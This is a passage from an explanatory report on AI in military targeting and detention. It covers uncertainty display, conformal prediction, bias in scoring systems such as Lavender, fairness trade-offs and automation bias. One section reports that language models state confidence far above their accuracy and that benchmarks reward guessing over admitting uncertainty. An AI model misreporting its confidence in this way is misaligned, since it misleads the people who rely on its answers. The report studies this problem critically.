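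The chance that a conclusion is true also depends on every premise behind it. The summary "launcher at known ammunition store" is true only if the vehicle is a launcher, the software has placed it at the right building, and the building still stores ammunition. Suppose the chances are 83%, 95% and 73%, the last being the share of records still correct after three months in the wartime example above. If the errors are independent, the summary has a 58% chance of being true. A screen that shows only the vehicle's score of 0.83 gives the user too much confidence in the summary. *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023) warns that in such chains a small fault in one algorithm's recommendation skews the next, and that finding the source of an error afterwards can become almost impossible.

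### Sets of labels, alarms and abstention

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Engineers first pick an acceptable error rate α, say 10%. They take n labelled pictures held out of training, say 999, and for each one they compute 1 minus the model's score for the true label. This value is high when the model rated the true label as unlikely. They sort the values from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, which here is the 900th.

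Suppose that value is 0.88. For each new picture, the software then keeps every label for which 1 minus the score is below 0.88. For the vehicle at the warehouses, 1 minus the score is 0.17 for launcher, 0.86 for truck and 0.97 for fire engine, so the screen shows "launcher or truck". A commander can now see that the picture is not enough to tell whether the vehicle is military, which was much less obvious from "launcher, 0.83".

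The guarantee is that at least 90% of such sets will contain the right label. It holds even for a bad model, which produces larger sets. It requires that the old and new pictures be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. It also holds only on average, and Cresswell and colleagues caution that it may not extend to subgroups. A system with 90% coverage overall could therefore do much worse on a rare category such as fire engines.

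Distribution shift, a change that makes the conditions of use differ from those of training or testing, breaks exchangeability. After a change of sensor like the one in the Air Force test, the sets could leave out the right label far more than 10% of the time, and the screen would look the same. The ICRC warns that training data can quickly lose their value once a conflict begins, because each side keeps changing its behaviour to surprise the other. Civilian behaviour changes too. Stewart and Hinds cite the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians during the evacuation. They point out that older video of the city would not have reflected how people behaved after the Taliban takeover. Deception is even harder to handle, because the enemy chooses what the sensor records and can use dummy launchers, for example, to make the guarantee worthless for the objects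 that matter.

A second safeguard is an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. The software can compare the model's internal description of a new picture with those of the training pictures and raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a limit. It can also run several separately trained models and check whether they disagree. If engineers set the distance limit so that 1% of ordinary pictures exceed it, a crane may well trigger the alarm. But if the model's internal description leaves out the features that distinguish a crane from an ordinary truck, the software will treat the two as alike. A sudden shift, such as the first snow, may set off the alarm for almost every picture, and users will then switch it off. A good decoy is unlikely to set off the alarm, because it is made to look familiar.

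A system can also abstain, which means withholding a label when its confidence is too low. Suppose a correct label scores 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and abstaining scores 0. Giving a label then scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds k / (k + 1). If k is 9, the threshold is 90%. Setting k means judging how serious a mistake is compared with the value of a correct label, so an armed force should not leave it to the engineers alone.

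Abstention works only if confidence scores are calibrated. The Air Force program was wrong three times out of four but stated 90% confidence, so it would have gone on labelling missiles even with a threshold of 85%. An enemy can also exploit abstention by producing more ambiguous objects than analysts can handle. When the software withholds a label, it must keep the object on the map as "unidentified". Otherwise, the map will show an empty road where there is a bus that the software could not classify.

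### When a language model states its confidence

A user can ask a language model how sure it is, but an answer such as "about 90%" is itself generated text. It may not match the probabilities the model computes when it chooses its words, and neither has to match how often the model is right.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested such statements in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard academic questions. They asked each model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The models of early 2025 answered fewer than 15% of the questions correctly, and their calibration errors exceeded 70 percentage points. (The measure squares the gaps before averaging, so it differs slightly from the ECE.) The test exaggerates the problem because its makers kept only questions that leading models got wrong. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. Still, users most need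 a model to report low confidence when questions are very hard.

The way developers grade models may be part of the cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. They propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer in advance, using the same arithmetic as above. OpenAI's post on the paper compared two of its models on short factual questions. The older model declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer one declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The newer model was clearly safer, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

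These results come from trivia and examinations, and summarizing an intelligence file is a different task. To use a model's stated confidence, a force would have to collect many such statements about its own files, compare them with what later proved true, and repeat the work for each new version of the model. Stewart and Hinds cite a study in which GPT-4's success rate on a mathematical problem fell from 83.6% to 35.2% within three months. Until someone has made this comparison, an interface should not show a language model's "90%" next to a detector's calibrated score as if the two numbers meant the same thing.

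### Whether people decide better when they see uncertainty

Even a well-calibrated confidence score is useful only if people act on it sensibly. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, tested this in two online experiments, partly at the US Army Research Laboratory. In the first, 445 people each made 40 decisions based on census, credit or school records, such as whether a student would pass. Some had no help, some saw an AI prediction, and some saw both the prediction and how uncertain it was. The prediction improved accuracy a lot. Adding the uncertainty improved it a little more, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and people's confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. In the second experiment, 600 people saw the uncertainty in four different formats, and the format made no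 significant difference.

To make sure the uncertainty estimates were good, the researchers checked them against the true answers before showing them to participants, and they stress that nobody could do this in real use. Their result is therefore closer to an upper limit for this kind of task. Only 7 of 148 participants with the uncertainty display and 2 of 150 without it did better than the AI alone.

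Cresswell and colleagues ran a similar trial with conformal sets. They randomly assigned 450 people to name objects in pictures shown for 0.22 seconds, identify the emotion in online comments, or classify names in sentences. On each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw a conformal set with about the same overall chance of containing the answer. People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three labels on all three tasks, and the effects were moderate. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. The model alone scored 67.2%, so both groups would have been more accurate on average if they had used its answers.

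Copying the model would have been a bad rule on the picture task, where people with conformal sets outperformed the model overall. But on categories where the model was weak, such as bandages and batteries, its suggestions tended to make people do worse than those working alone. A military user faces this problem with any category that is poorly represented in the training data.

Other results suggest that prediction sets help only under some conditions. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang and Kamali (2024) found that on easy images, sets were no better than one label or a fixed list, and sometimes worse. Sets had some advantage on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) raises a theoretical problem, which is that a set does not determine how a person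 should best use it. An officer who reads "launcher or truck" may treat the two as equally likely, choose the more dangerous one, or send the drone back. The force's procedures must therefore specify how officers should act on a set.

People can also misuse information about how reliable an AI is. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right only 49.8% of the time, and explanations then made them more confident but not more accurate. If the AI's record held for these questions, they rejected a lot of good advice. The published statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the exact figures deserve little weight. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examined how an AI's displayed confidence affects people's self-confidence. Most participants started out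 less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level meant becoming more confident. With an overconfident system, that would make users overconfident too.

The Marusich and Cresswell trials also gave participants the right answer after every decision, which let them learn how far to trust the display. A targeting officer may wait months for such feedback or never get it. None of these experiments put officers in charge of lethal decisions. The results support showing calibrated uncertainty, though the gain is modest at best, and they give no reason to show scores that nobody has checked.

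### Dorsey on numbers and proportionality

A further objection is that some decisions should not rest on a number at all. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that reliance on computation can displace the judgement that proportionality requires. She traces this reliance to the Vietnam War, when the US military scored villages on how far it had "pacified" them, although the inputs were subjective and people manipulated the data. Her more recent example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher-level approval. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

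Dorsey accepts that the cut-off was meant to send difficult cases to higher command and never defined what was lawful. But she worries that a commander who may accept up to ten deaths without asking anyone can start to treat ten as normal. This is an example of anchoring, in which the first number people hear pulls their later judgements towards it. Casualty models also often omit secondary explosions and longer-term effects, such as a hospital losing its power. And the number draws attention to the final weighing of harm against military advantage, when the law first requires commanders to take every feasible precaution to avoid the harm. Geairon (2026) argues that in attacks affecting civilian infrastructure, AI systems shape what decision-makers can foresee, compare and justify, and so change how they apply the law.

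The reply is that a commander has to form some expectation of civilian harm, and an estimate built on population data may be better than an impression. The ICRC does not object to commanders using computerised estimates as one source of information about proportionality, as long as they make the legal decision themselves. Dorsey herself accepts that such tools can inform the decision.

The disagreement narrows once it is clear what the number represents. An estimate of four deaths is a prediction, and investigators can later compare many such predictions with what happened, at least where they can reach the site. They could not test an output of "proportionate, 87%" in the same way, because no one can observe at the site whether the harm was excessive. Developers could only calibrate the program against earlier commanders' decisions, both good and bad.

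Estimates are probably most useful for the precautions that Dorsey puts first. If the model predicts four deaths from a strike at noon and one at midnight, the commander has a reason to wait, even if both figures are too low by half. That error matters far more when the commander decides whether the deaths still expected would be excessive, because that judgement depends on the number itself, not only on which option has the lower estimate.

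## Bias in systems that score people

The scoring system in the province example wrongly flagged 5% of civilians on average, but the rate could have been 2% for shopkeepers and 20% for migrant workers. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a background paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2024) note that some experts use "bias" neutrally for any skew in performance. In that sense, a self-driving car trained on data from London is biased towards London. States that raise the subject in arms-control talks worry about unfairness, so Blanchard and Bruun propose limiting the term to skewed performance that leads a system to treat people differently, without justification, according to characteristics such as race, gender or class.

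### How bias enters a score

A scoring model learns from the people an armed force already knows about, so its results depend on whom the force has watched. Suppose two valleys have equal populations and 300 fighters each. The army has flown drones over the northern valley for years and has identified 150 of its fighters, but only 30 of those in the southern valley. A model trained on these records will wrongly rate northerners as five times as likely to be fighters. Blanchard and Bruun similarly point out that a dataset can correctly record every terrorist cell a force has targeted and still be skewed, because the force looked harder at some places and groups than at others. If the army then uses the scores to send more patrols north, the patrols will find more northern fighters, and the gap in the records will grow. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications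 of Bias in Military AI*, stresses that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it.

Someone must also decide which past cases to label as fighters. The best-known example is Lavender. Citing six Israeli intelligence officers, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army used the system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects. The military says that the output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Fortune (2024) reports that developers trained Lavender to recognise the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives, and that the dataset also included some civil defence workers. If the developers labelled these workers as operatives, the model may have learned to treat a rescuer's habits, such as hurrying to bombed buildings, as signs of membership.

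Nobody can observe membership of an armed group directly, so models rely on proxies, measurable traits that stand in for it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes Lavender as a system in which people specify the attributes of a Hamas member and the machine finds Palestinians who match. Age and sex are the crudest proxies, and armed forces used them before AI. Blanchard and Bruun cite research on counterinsurgency and drone warfare, in which forces assumed that men of a certain age in a certain place were lawful targets. One of Abraham's sources said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, just to make sure the target was male. This check can only catch women flagged by mistake. If the model already uses sex as an input, nearly everyone it wrongly flags will be a man, so the check will catch almost none of its mistakes.

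Contacts and phones are weak proxies because people share, lend and inherit them. The Philadelphia Inquirer, relaying Abraham's findings, mentions people who had the same name as a Hamas member or had taken over a phone number. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, describe a hypothetical system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them.

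Movement and behaviour are just as ambiguous. A group of men with rifles may be hunting or on their way to a celebration, and a crowd around a building may have come to pray. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, the longer report by Bruun and Bo, adds that a system with little data on people with psychosocial, intellectual or sensory impairments may interpret shouting or a lack of response as hostile. For example, it might classify a deaf man as hostile because he keeps walking after soldiers order him to stop.

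A model can still be biased after sex or ethnicity is deleted from its data. Blanchard and Bruun warn that it can reproduce social stereotypes from patterns in the remaining data that its developers are unlikely to notice. For example, a home district may reveal ethnicity, and phone use may reveal sex. The deletion also makes bias harder to find, because testers can't compare errors between men and women without a record of each person's sex.

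A score becomes a flag only when somebody sets a threshold. Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Fortune reports that before the Hamas-led attacks of 7 October 2023, the Israeli army allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the person was a senior operative, but that it seems to have killed much more indiscriminately afterwards. Lowering a threshold can affect groups differently. Suppose a force lowers it from 80 to 60. In a district with many migrant workers, 300 civilians have scores between these values because of their phones and contacts, compared with 40 in the next district. All 340 now get a flag, though neither the model nor their behaviour has changed.

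Bias can also cause a system that estimates how many people are near a target to miss civilians. Bruun and Bo give the examples of a detector trained on few images of people in wheelchairs and a system that uses phone activity as a proxy for civilian presence. If a third of the residents of a block have no phone and the system counts 40 people, about 60 live there, and the commander's estimate of civilian harm starts from a count that is too low. War makes such gaps larger. According to SIPRI, the share of people with disabilities has risen from around 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during conflict, so a model trained on pre-war data would underestimate their number.

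### Why error rates cannot all be equal

The false-positive rate for a group is the number of its civilians who get a flag, divided by the number of all its civilians. Suppose a force scores 10,000 people in a hill district and 10,000 on the coast. The hills have 500 fighters and the coast has 100. In both places the system flags 80% of the fighters, and half of all its flags are right:

| | Hills | Coast |
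|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 500 | 100 |
| Civilians | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Fighters flagged | 400 | 80 |
| Civilians flagged | 400 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 4.2% | 0.8% |

A flag is equally reliable in both districts, so a board member would probably consider this system fair. A civilian in the hills would disagree, because he is five times as likely as one on the coast to be flagged.

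Better engineering cannot remove this conflict unless it nearly eliminates errors. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of risk scores for criminal defendants, shows why with one equation:

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × d

Here p is the share of fighters in the group, v the share of flags that are right, and d the share of fighters flagged. The false-positive rate is 0.05 / 0.95 × 1 × 0.8, or 4.2%, in the hills and 0.01 / 0.99 × 1 × 0.8, or 0.8%, on the coast. If v and d are the same in both groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must differ too.

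Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar theorem for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Fighters have the same average score in both groups.
- Civilians have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups contain the same share of fighters. Let p be a group's share of fighters, y the average score of its fighters and x the average score of its civilians, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals p, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y). The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so p must be the same too. The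 only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1 and the first equation holds for any p.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal shares. Their theorem applies to human judgement as well as software, so a force that replaced its model with officers who rated the files would face the same choice.

Somebody therefore has to decide which equality to give up, and Chouldechova lists three options. The table keeps v and d equal and accepts unequal false-positive rates. A force could instead lower the false-positive rate in the hills to 0.8% and keep half of the flags right, but the system would then find only 15% of the fighters there. Or the force could make d and the false-positive rate equal and let the reliability of flags differ. If it did this by raising the coastal rate to 4.2% to match the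 hills, only 16% of coastal flags would be right and about 340 more civilians would be flagged, while nobody in the hills would be safer from a wrong flag. Chouldechova thinks letting reliability differ may be the best option in some settings, for instance through a separate threshold for each group, but the coastal example shows that equal rates can simply mean more errors.

The harm from unequal false-positive rates also depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova shows that when flagged people get one penalty and everyone else gets another, the average penalty for innocent people differs between two groups by the difference between the penalties times the difference between the groups' false-positive rates. If every flag led to 90 days of internment, civilians in the hills would lose an average of 3.1 more days each than civilians on the coast. If a flag led only to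 a two-hour interview, the gap would be about four minutes.

For a detention board, equal reliability is probably the better choice, since otherwise the same flag would mean different things in different files. But the force can defend the resulting unequal burden on civilians in the hills only if a flag starts an inquiry rather than settling it. Developers can calculate the harm each option would do. The commander and legal adviser who will answer for the system should choose between the options in writing before anyone uses it.

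### What the ICRC and SIPRI ask for

In the fourth of its preliminary recommendations, the ICRC asks developers and users to mitigate bias based on gender, race, ethnicity, disability and similar characteristics in a system's design, use, data and training methods. Where feasible and appropriate, they should break data down by sex, age and disability. They should also enrich the data on civilians, use datasets that suit the context, and involve advisers from varied disciplines and backgrounds. The breakdown by group is the most useful of these measures, because nobody can calculate a false-positive rate for women or deaf people without it. The recommendation does not specify how much difference between groups is tolerable or address the conflict between kinds of equality.

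Bruun and Bo write in a report for SIPRI that bias may contribute to a breach of the rule of distinction if it leads a commander to attack a misidentified civilian. If bias hides civilians near the target, the proportionality assessment may be wrong. Much depends on whether the force could reasonably have foreseen the bias. A breach of the duty to take precautions does not require intent, and Bruun and Bo argue that negligent choice of data, such as relying only on Western media, may be enough. Others they cite reply that the law gives armed forces broad discretion in defining what a target looks like.

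The law on discrimination is clearer for detention than for targeting. International humanitarian law forbids "adverse distinction", or discrimination based on race, sex, religion and similar characteristics. This rule protects people in the hands of a party to the conflict, including detainees, but states and lawyers have not settled whether it also applies to attacks. A detention score that adds points for ethnicity is therefore easier to challenge than a targeting score that does the same. The rule could also make it difficult for a force to set separate thresholds by ethnicity to equalise its errors, because the force would have to show an objective and reasonable justification for treating similar people differently.

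Bruun and Bo accept that nobody can remove bias entirely. They recommend data that match the place of use, tests for discriminatory outputs, diverse development teams, training, and several layers of verification. They also acknowledge that collecting representative data on a minority may require more surveillance of that minority. Their evidence comes from existing literature, five interviews, and a workshop in February 2025, where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. It is good evidence of what can go wrong, but it can't establish how often such failures happen in war or how well the remedies work.

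### What a bias notice would contain

The experts whom Bruun and Bo consulted wanted operators to know what data a system was trained on, how people labelled the data, and how the system performed in tests. A board with one man's file in front of it needs this information for people like him. For the man from the checkpoint, who had a score of 71, the screen might read:

> In the June test, this system wrongly flagged about 4 in 100 civilians from the hill district, where this man lives, and about 1 in 100 from the coast. Only 12 migrant workers took part, too few to give a rate. His score would be 52 without the eleven calls, 61 without the money transfer, or 63 if the file listed him as female.

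The warning about migrant workers matters even if the system made no mistakes with them in testing. If it wrongly flagged 22% of such workers, a test of 12 would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of showing no wrong flags. Testers would need to find no wrong flags among about 300 such workers to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%.

Software can produce each of the last three numbers by removing or changing one entry in the file and recalculating the score. The board can use these numbers to decide what to investigate, which here is mainly why the man called the bomb-maker. It can also see that eight points come from his sex, which he can't explain or change. The reductions don't have to add up, because a model may add more points for calls and a transfer together than for the two separately. Eight points may also be too low, because changing "male" to "female"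 leaves in place any other entries that reveal his sex.

A notice can also do harm. If it gave the share of fighters as 5% in the hills and 1% on the coast, a board might become more suspicious of everyone from the hills, although internment requires reasons specific to the individual. Showing how often the system wrongly flags people from the hills carries less of this risk. Bruun and Bo leave open whether asking users to spot bias would overburden them in fast operations. This concern is much stronger for an officer with minutes to decide on a strike than for a board reviewing a file.

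### Measuring bias without reliable labels

Testers can measure these error rates only if they know who is a fighter and who is a civilian, and in war they rarely do. Chouldechova raises a similar problem with her own data, since many offenders are never caught. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, a comparison of error rates between groups may mislead.

Suppose the system flags 240 of the 300 fighters in each of the two valleys. The army has identified half of the fighters in the north and a tenth of those in the south, and testers know only about these. If identification is unrelated to the scores, testers would count 120 of the northern flags as right and 120 as wrong, compared with 24 right and 216 wrong in the south. The system would seem to wrongly flag far more civilians in the south, but all these "civilians" are fighters whom the army hasn't identified.

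Labels that come from the operations themselves may be even worse. If a force records every man it kills as a fighter, every flag that leads to a man's death will count as correct. This is one reason to be cautious about the 10% error rate reported for Lavender. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, relays the claim that the military considered this rate tolerable, and finds no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. The 10% could be the share of flags that were wrong, which is 100 of every 1,000 people flagged, or the share of civilians who were flagged, which is 100,000 of every million. Either way, the rate depends on whether the people checking the flags counted a civil defence worker as a mistake.

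The objection is strongest against two of the measures, the share of flags that are right and the share of fighters missed, because both require testers to know who the fighters are. To measure a false-positive rate, testers need only people they know are civilians. A force could ask people it has independently confirmed are civilians, such as teachers, nurses and market traders, to let it score their data. If it scored 2,000 from the hills and 2,000 from the coast and wrongly flagged 84 and 16 of them, respectively, it would find the false-positive rates of 4.2% and 0.8% without identifying any fighters.

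People who agree to join such a panel may lead more settled lives than those who refuse, so the rates may be too low. Few people in an occupied district will want to hand their phone records to a foreign army, and those who do may be in danger if the armed group finds out. The force would need strict limits on what it keeps and a ban on using the data against the volunteers.

Other tests do not require fighters' or volunteers' files. A force can change one entry in anyone's file, such as sex or use of a prepaid phone, and recalculate the score to see how much the model relies on that entry. It can also test whether a detector misses people in wheelchairs by filming actors whose number and position it knows. A board cannot use these tests to determine how many of the flags in its files are correct. If a force has no usable test for a group, the screen should show that group's error rate as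 "unknown", and the board should not count the score as evidence against anyone in that group.

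## How users respond and what interfaces can change

Users may approve everything a system shows them, or nothing, even when the screen displays an accurate error rate. Automation bias can lead them to accept wrong outputs, such as a furniture lorry labelled "launcher". They may also reject correct outputs because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to discard a machine's advice even when the evidence favours relying on it.

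People have been killed after operators relied on faulty automated output and after operators rejected correct output, so rejecting an output is not always the cautious choice. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these accidents partly to faults in automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

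Automation bias can also make users miss problems because the system raised no alert. Researchers call this an error of omission, whereas following a wrong output is an error of commission. The CENTCOM staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike may have made an error of omission.

### Why an approval rate proves little

Let q be the share of outputs that are right, r the share of right outputs that users reject, and w the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Then

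approval rate = q × (1 − r) + (1 − q) × w

Suppose 900 of 1,000 recommendations are right, and officers approve 900. A careful group might reject 9 right recommendations and accept 9 wrong ones. A group that approves nine out of ten without looking would reject about 90 right ones and accept about 90 wrong ones. Because both groups approve 90%, a force can't tell from the approval rate how often users accept right and wrong recommendations, even if it knows what share are right. It can measure this only by running exercises with known answers, including cases where the system's output is wrong. A low approval rate is just as ambiguous, since a group that rejects half of all recommendations at random still accepts about half of the wrong ones.

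This matters for the Lavender debate. Abraham's source, who spent about 20 seconds on each person, probably let many wrong outputs through, but his account does not include a number. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the early accounts of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, an officer who approved a weak recommendation may have been following the rules, and a better interface would not have changed those rules.

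### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge, from features such as the shape of the tail, whether aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had ten rounds with partly or fully hidden features and 7 or 10 seconds per picture. They answered, saw a recommendation (except in a control condition), and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether that source had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

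People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The predicted probability of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who had done well during practice switched less. Switching can improve an answer, so these probabilities measure reliance rather than error. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

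In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer from the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. The researchers' model predicts that when the AI is wrong, cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

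Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. Their counts do not support this conclusion well. The design would produce about 524 easier AI trials for the cadets (236 × 5 × 4/9), and the analysis includes 516, so it must include many trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Because "rejecting" here means not switching, a cadet who was right from the start, and whose answer the AI confirmed, seems to count as having rejected the advice. The researchers acknowledge that some people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it.

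The finding about wrong advice is stronger, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. Cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and the surveys were three years apart. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice aircraft right compared with 52% for the civilians. The difference in how the two groups handled wrong advice remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, trust in AI, AI background, age and sex. But AI background had no significant effect of its own in that analysis, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to the cadets' AI courses.

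A larger military study challenges the usual concern about automation bias. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially when expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He criticises legal scholars for repeating the assumption of such bias until it risks becoming conventional wisdom, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

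The difference between approval rates for human and AI recommendations measures relative trust. If officers approve 70% of wrong recommendations from humans and 60% of wrong ones from the AI, they are more suspicious of the AI but still accept most of its errors. A short experiment may also miss a bias that develops over months of good results, as officers see a long run of correct labels and learn to regard checking as a waste of time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

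### Whether people and AI do better together

Evidence from civilian tasks is much broader. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger on tasks that required choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27).

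When people alone were better than the AI, combining the two beat either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team found both patterns using the same set-up for several tasks. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

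If this holds for targeting, a skilled image analyst may be good at catching a detector's errors, while an officer who cannot judge the image unaided adds little protection against them. But results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular system. The averages also combine two kinds of error, and a force may care far more about one than the other.

### What the ICRC asks of an interface

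In its second preliminary recommendation, the ICRC says developers should design interfaces that present information coherently, without overwhelming users so much that they can no longer engage with it, and that allow users to challenge the output. To make this possible, developers should maximise transparency, including about how the algorithms work and the causal link between inputs and outputs.

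These demands can conflict. A screen that lists the weight of every input is transparent, but few officers could use it at night with sixty finds waiting. The recommendation also does not specify what happens after a challenge. If the user can only close the window, the next user will see the same unqualified label. A challenged output should instead carry a "disputed" mark, like the one for database entries, that is visible to everyone who relies on it.

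An expert report that Anna Rosalie Greipl drafted for the Geneva Academy (2024), with contributions from two ICRC staff, is part of the background to the recommendations. It grew out of two online workshops in November 2022, according to the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making*. The ICRC's submission to the UN cites the report for the finding that automation bias is particularly pronounced under pressure and stress. A related article, *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (Zhou and Greipl, 2024), proposes limits on both the design and the use of these systems, so it does not rely on users alone to solve the problem.

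The report summarizes expert opinion, but Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment offers some support for the finding about pressure. Participants switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Some of the extra switching may have been sensible, because the pictures in those rounds could hide a feature that participants needed.

### Explanations

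An explanation is meant to let users check how the software reached its output. When software labels a picture, for example, it can colour the pixels that most influenced the label. If those pixels show only a shadow on the ground, the analyst has a good reason to reject the label "launcher". But an explanation also makes the output look well considered, and a busy user may trust the output more without reading the explanation.

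In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI's advice improved participants' results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference across their experiments. Kahn and colleagues add that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

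The Israeli experiment had a more favourable result. When participants received more detailed information, the gap between their evaluations of AI and human advice disappeared, and the researchers describe the evaluations as more thoughtful. This is an improvement only if the AI's recommendations were as good as the human ones, because if they were worse, the extra detail removed a justified suspicion.

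Explanations are probably most useful when they point to something the user can check independently. An analyst can compare a dated photograph with another photograph, but cannot verify a statement that "vehicle shape contributed 62% to this result".

### Making users think before they see the output

If users give their own judgement before they see the system's output, the output cannot anchor that judgement. They also notice disagreements with the system that they could easily miss if they saw its output first. A related measure hides the output until the user requests it, so users who are already sure can decide without it.

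In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions to 199 participants, whose task was to replace ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates. Some participants decided first and then saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it. Taken together, these designs led participants to accept fewer wrong suggestions than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thought. A force that chooses software by user satisfaction may therefore choose the version whose users accept more wrong suggestions.

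Having users decide before they see the AI's advice does not stop all of them from deferring to wrong advice. Everyone in the two aircraft experiments answered first, yet civilians still switched from a right answer to a wrong one in roughly 18% of the trials with wrong AI advice. The experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much worse that order would have been. Users who answer first might also defend their answer against correct advice.

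Both measures suit questions about an object the analyst is already examining, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher. They don't suit detection, because an analyst can't request a label for a vehicle nobody has noticed. A warning about possible civilians should appear at once, even if nobody has asked for it.

### Contrary evidence and written reasons

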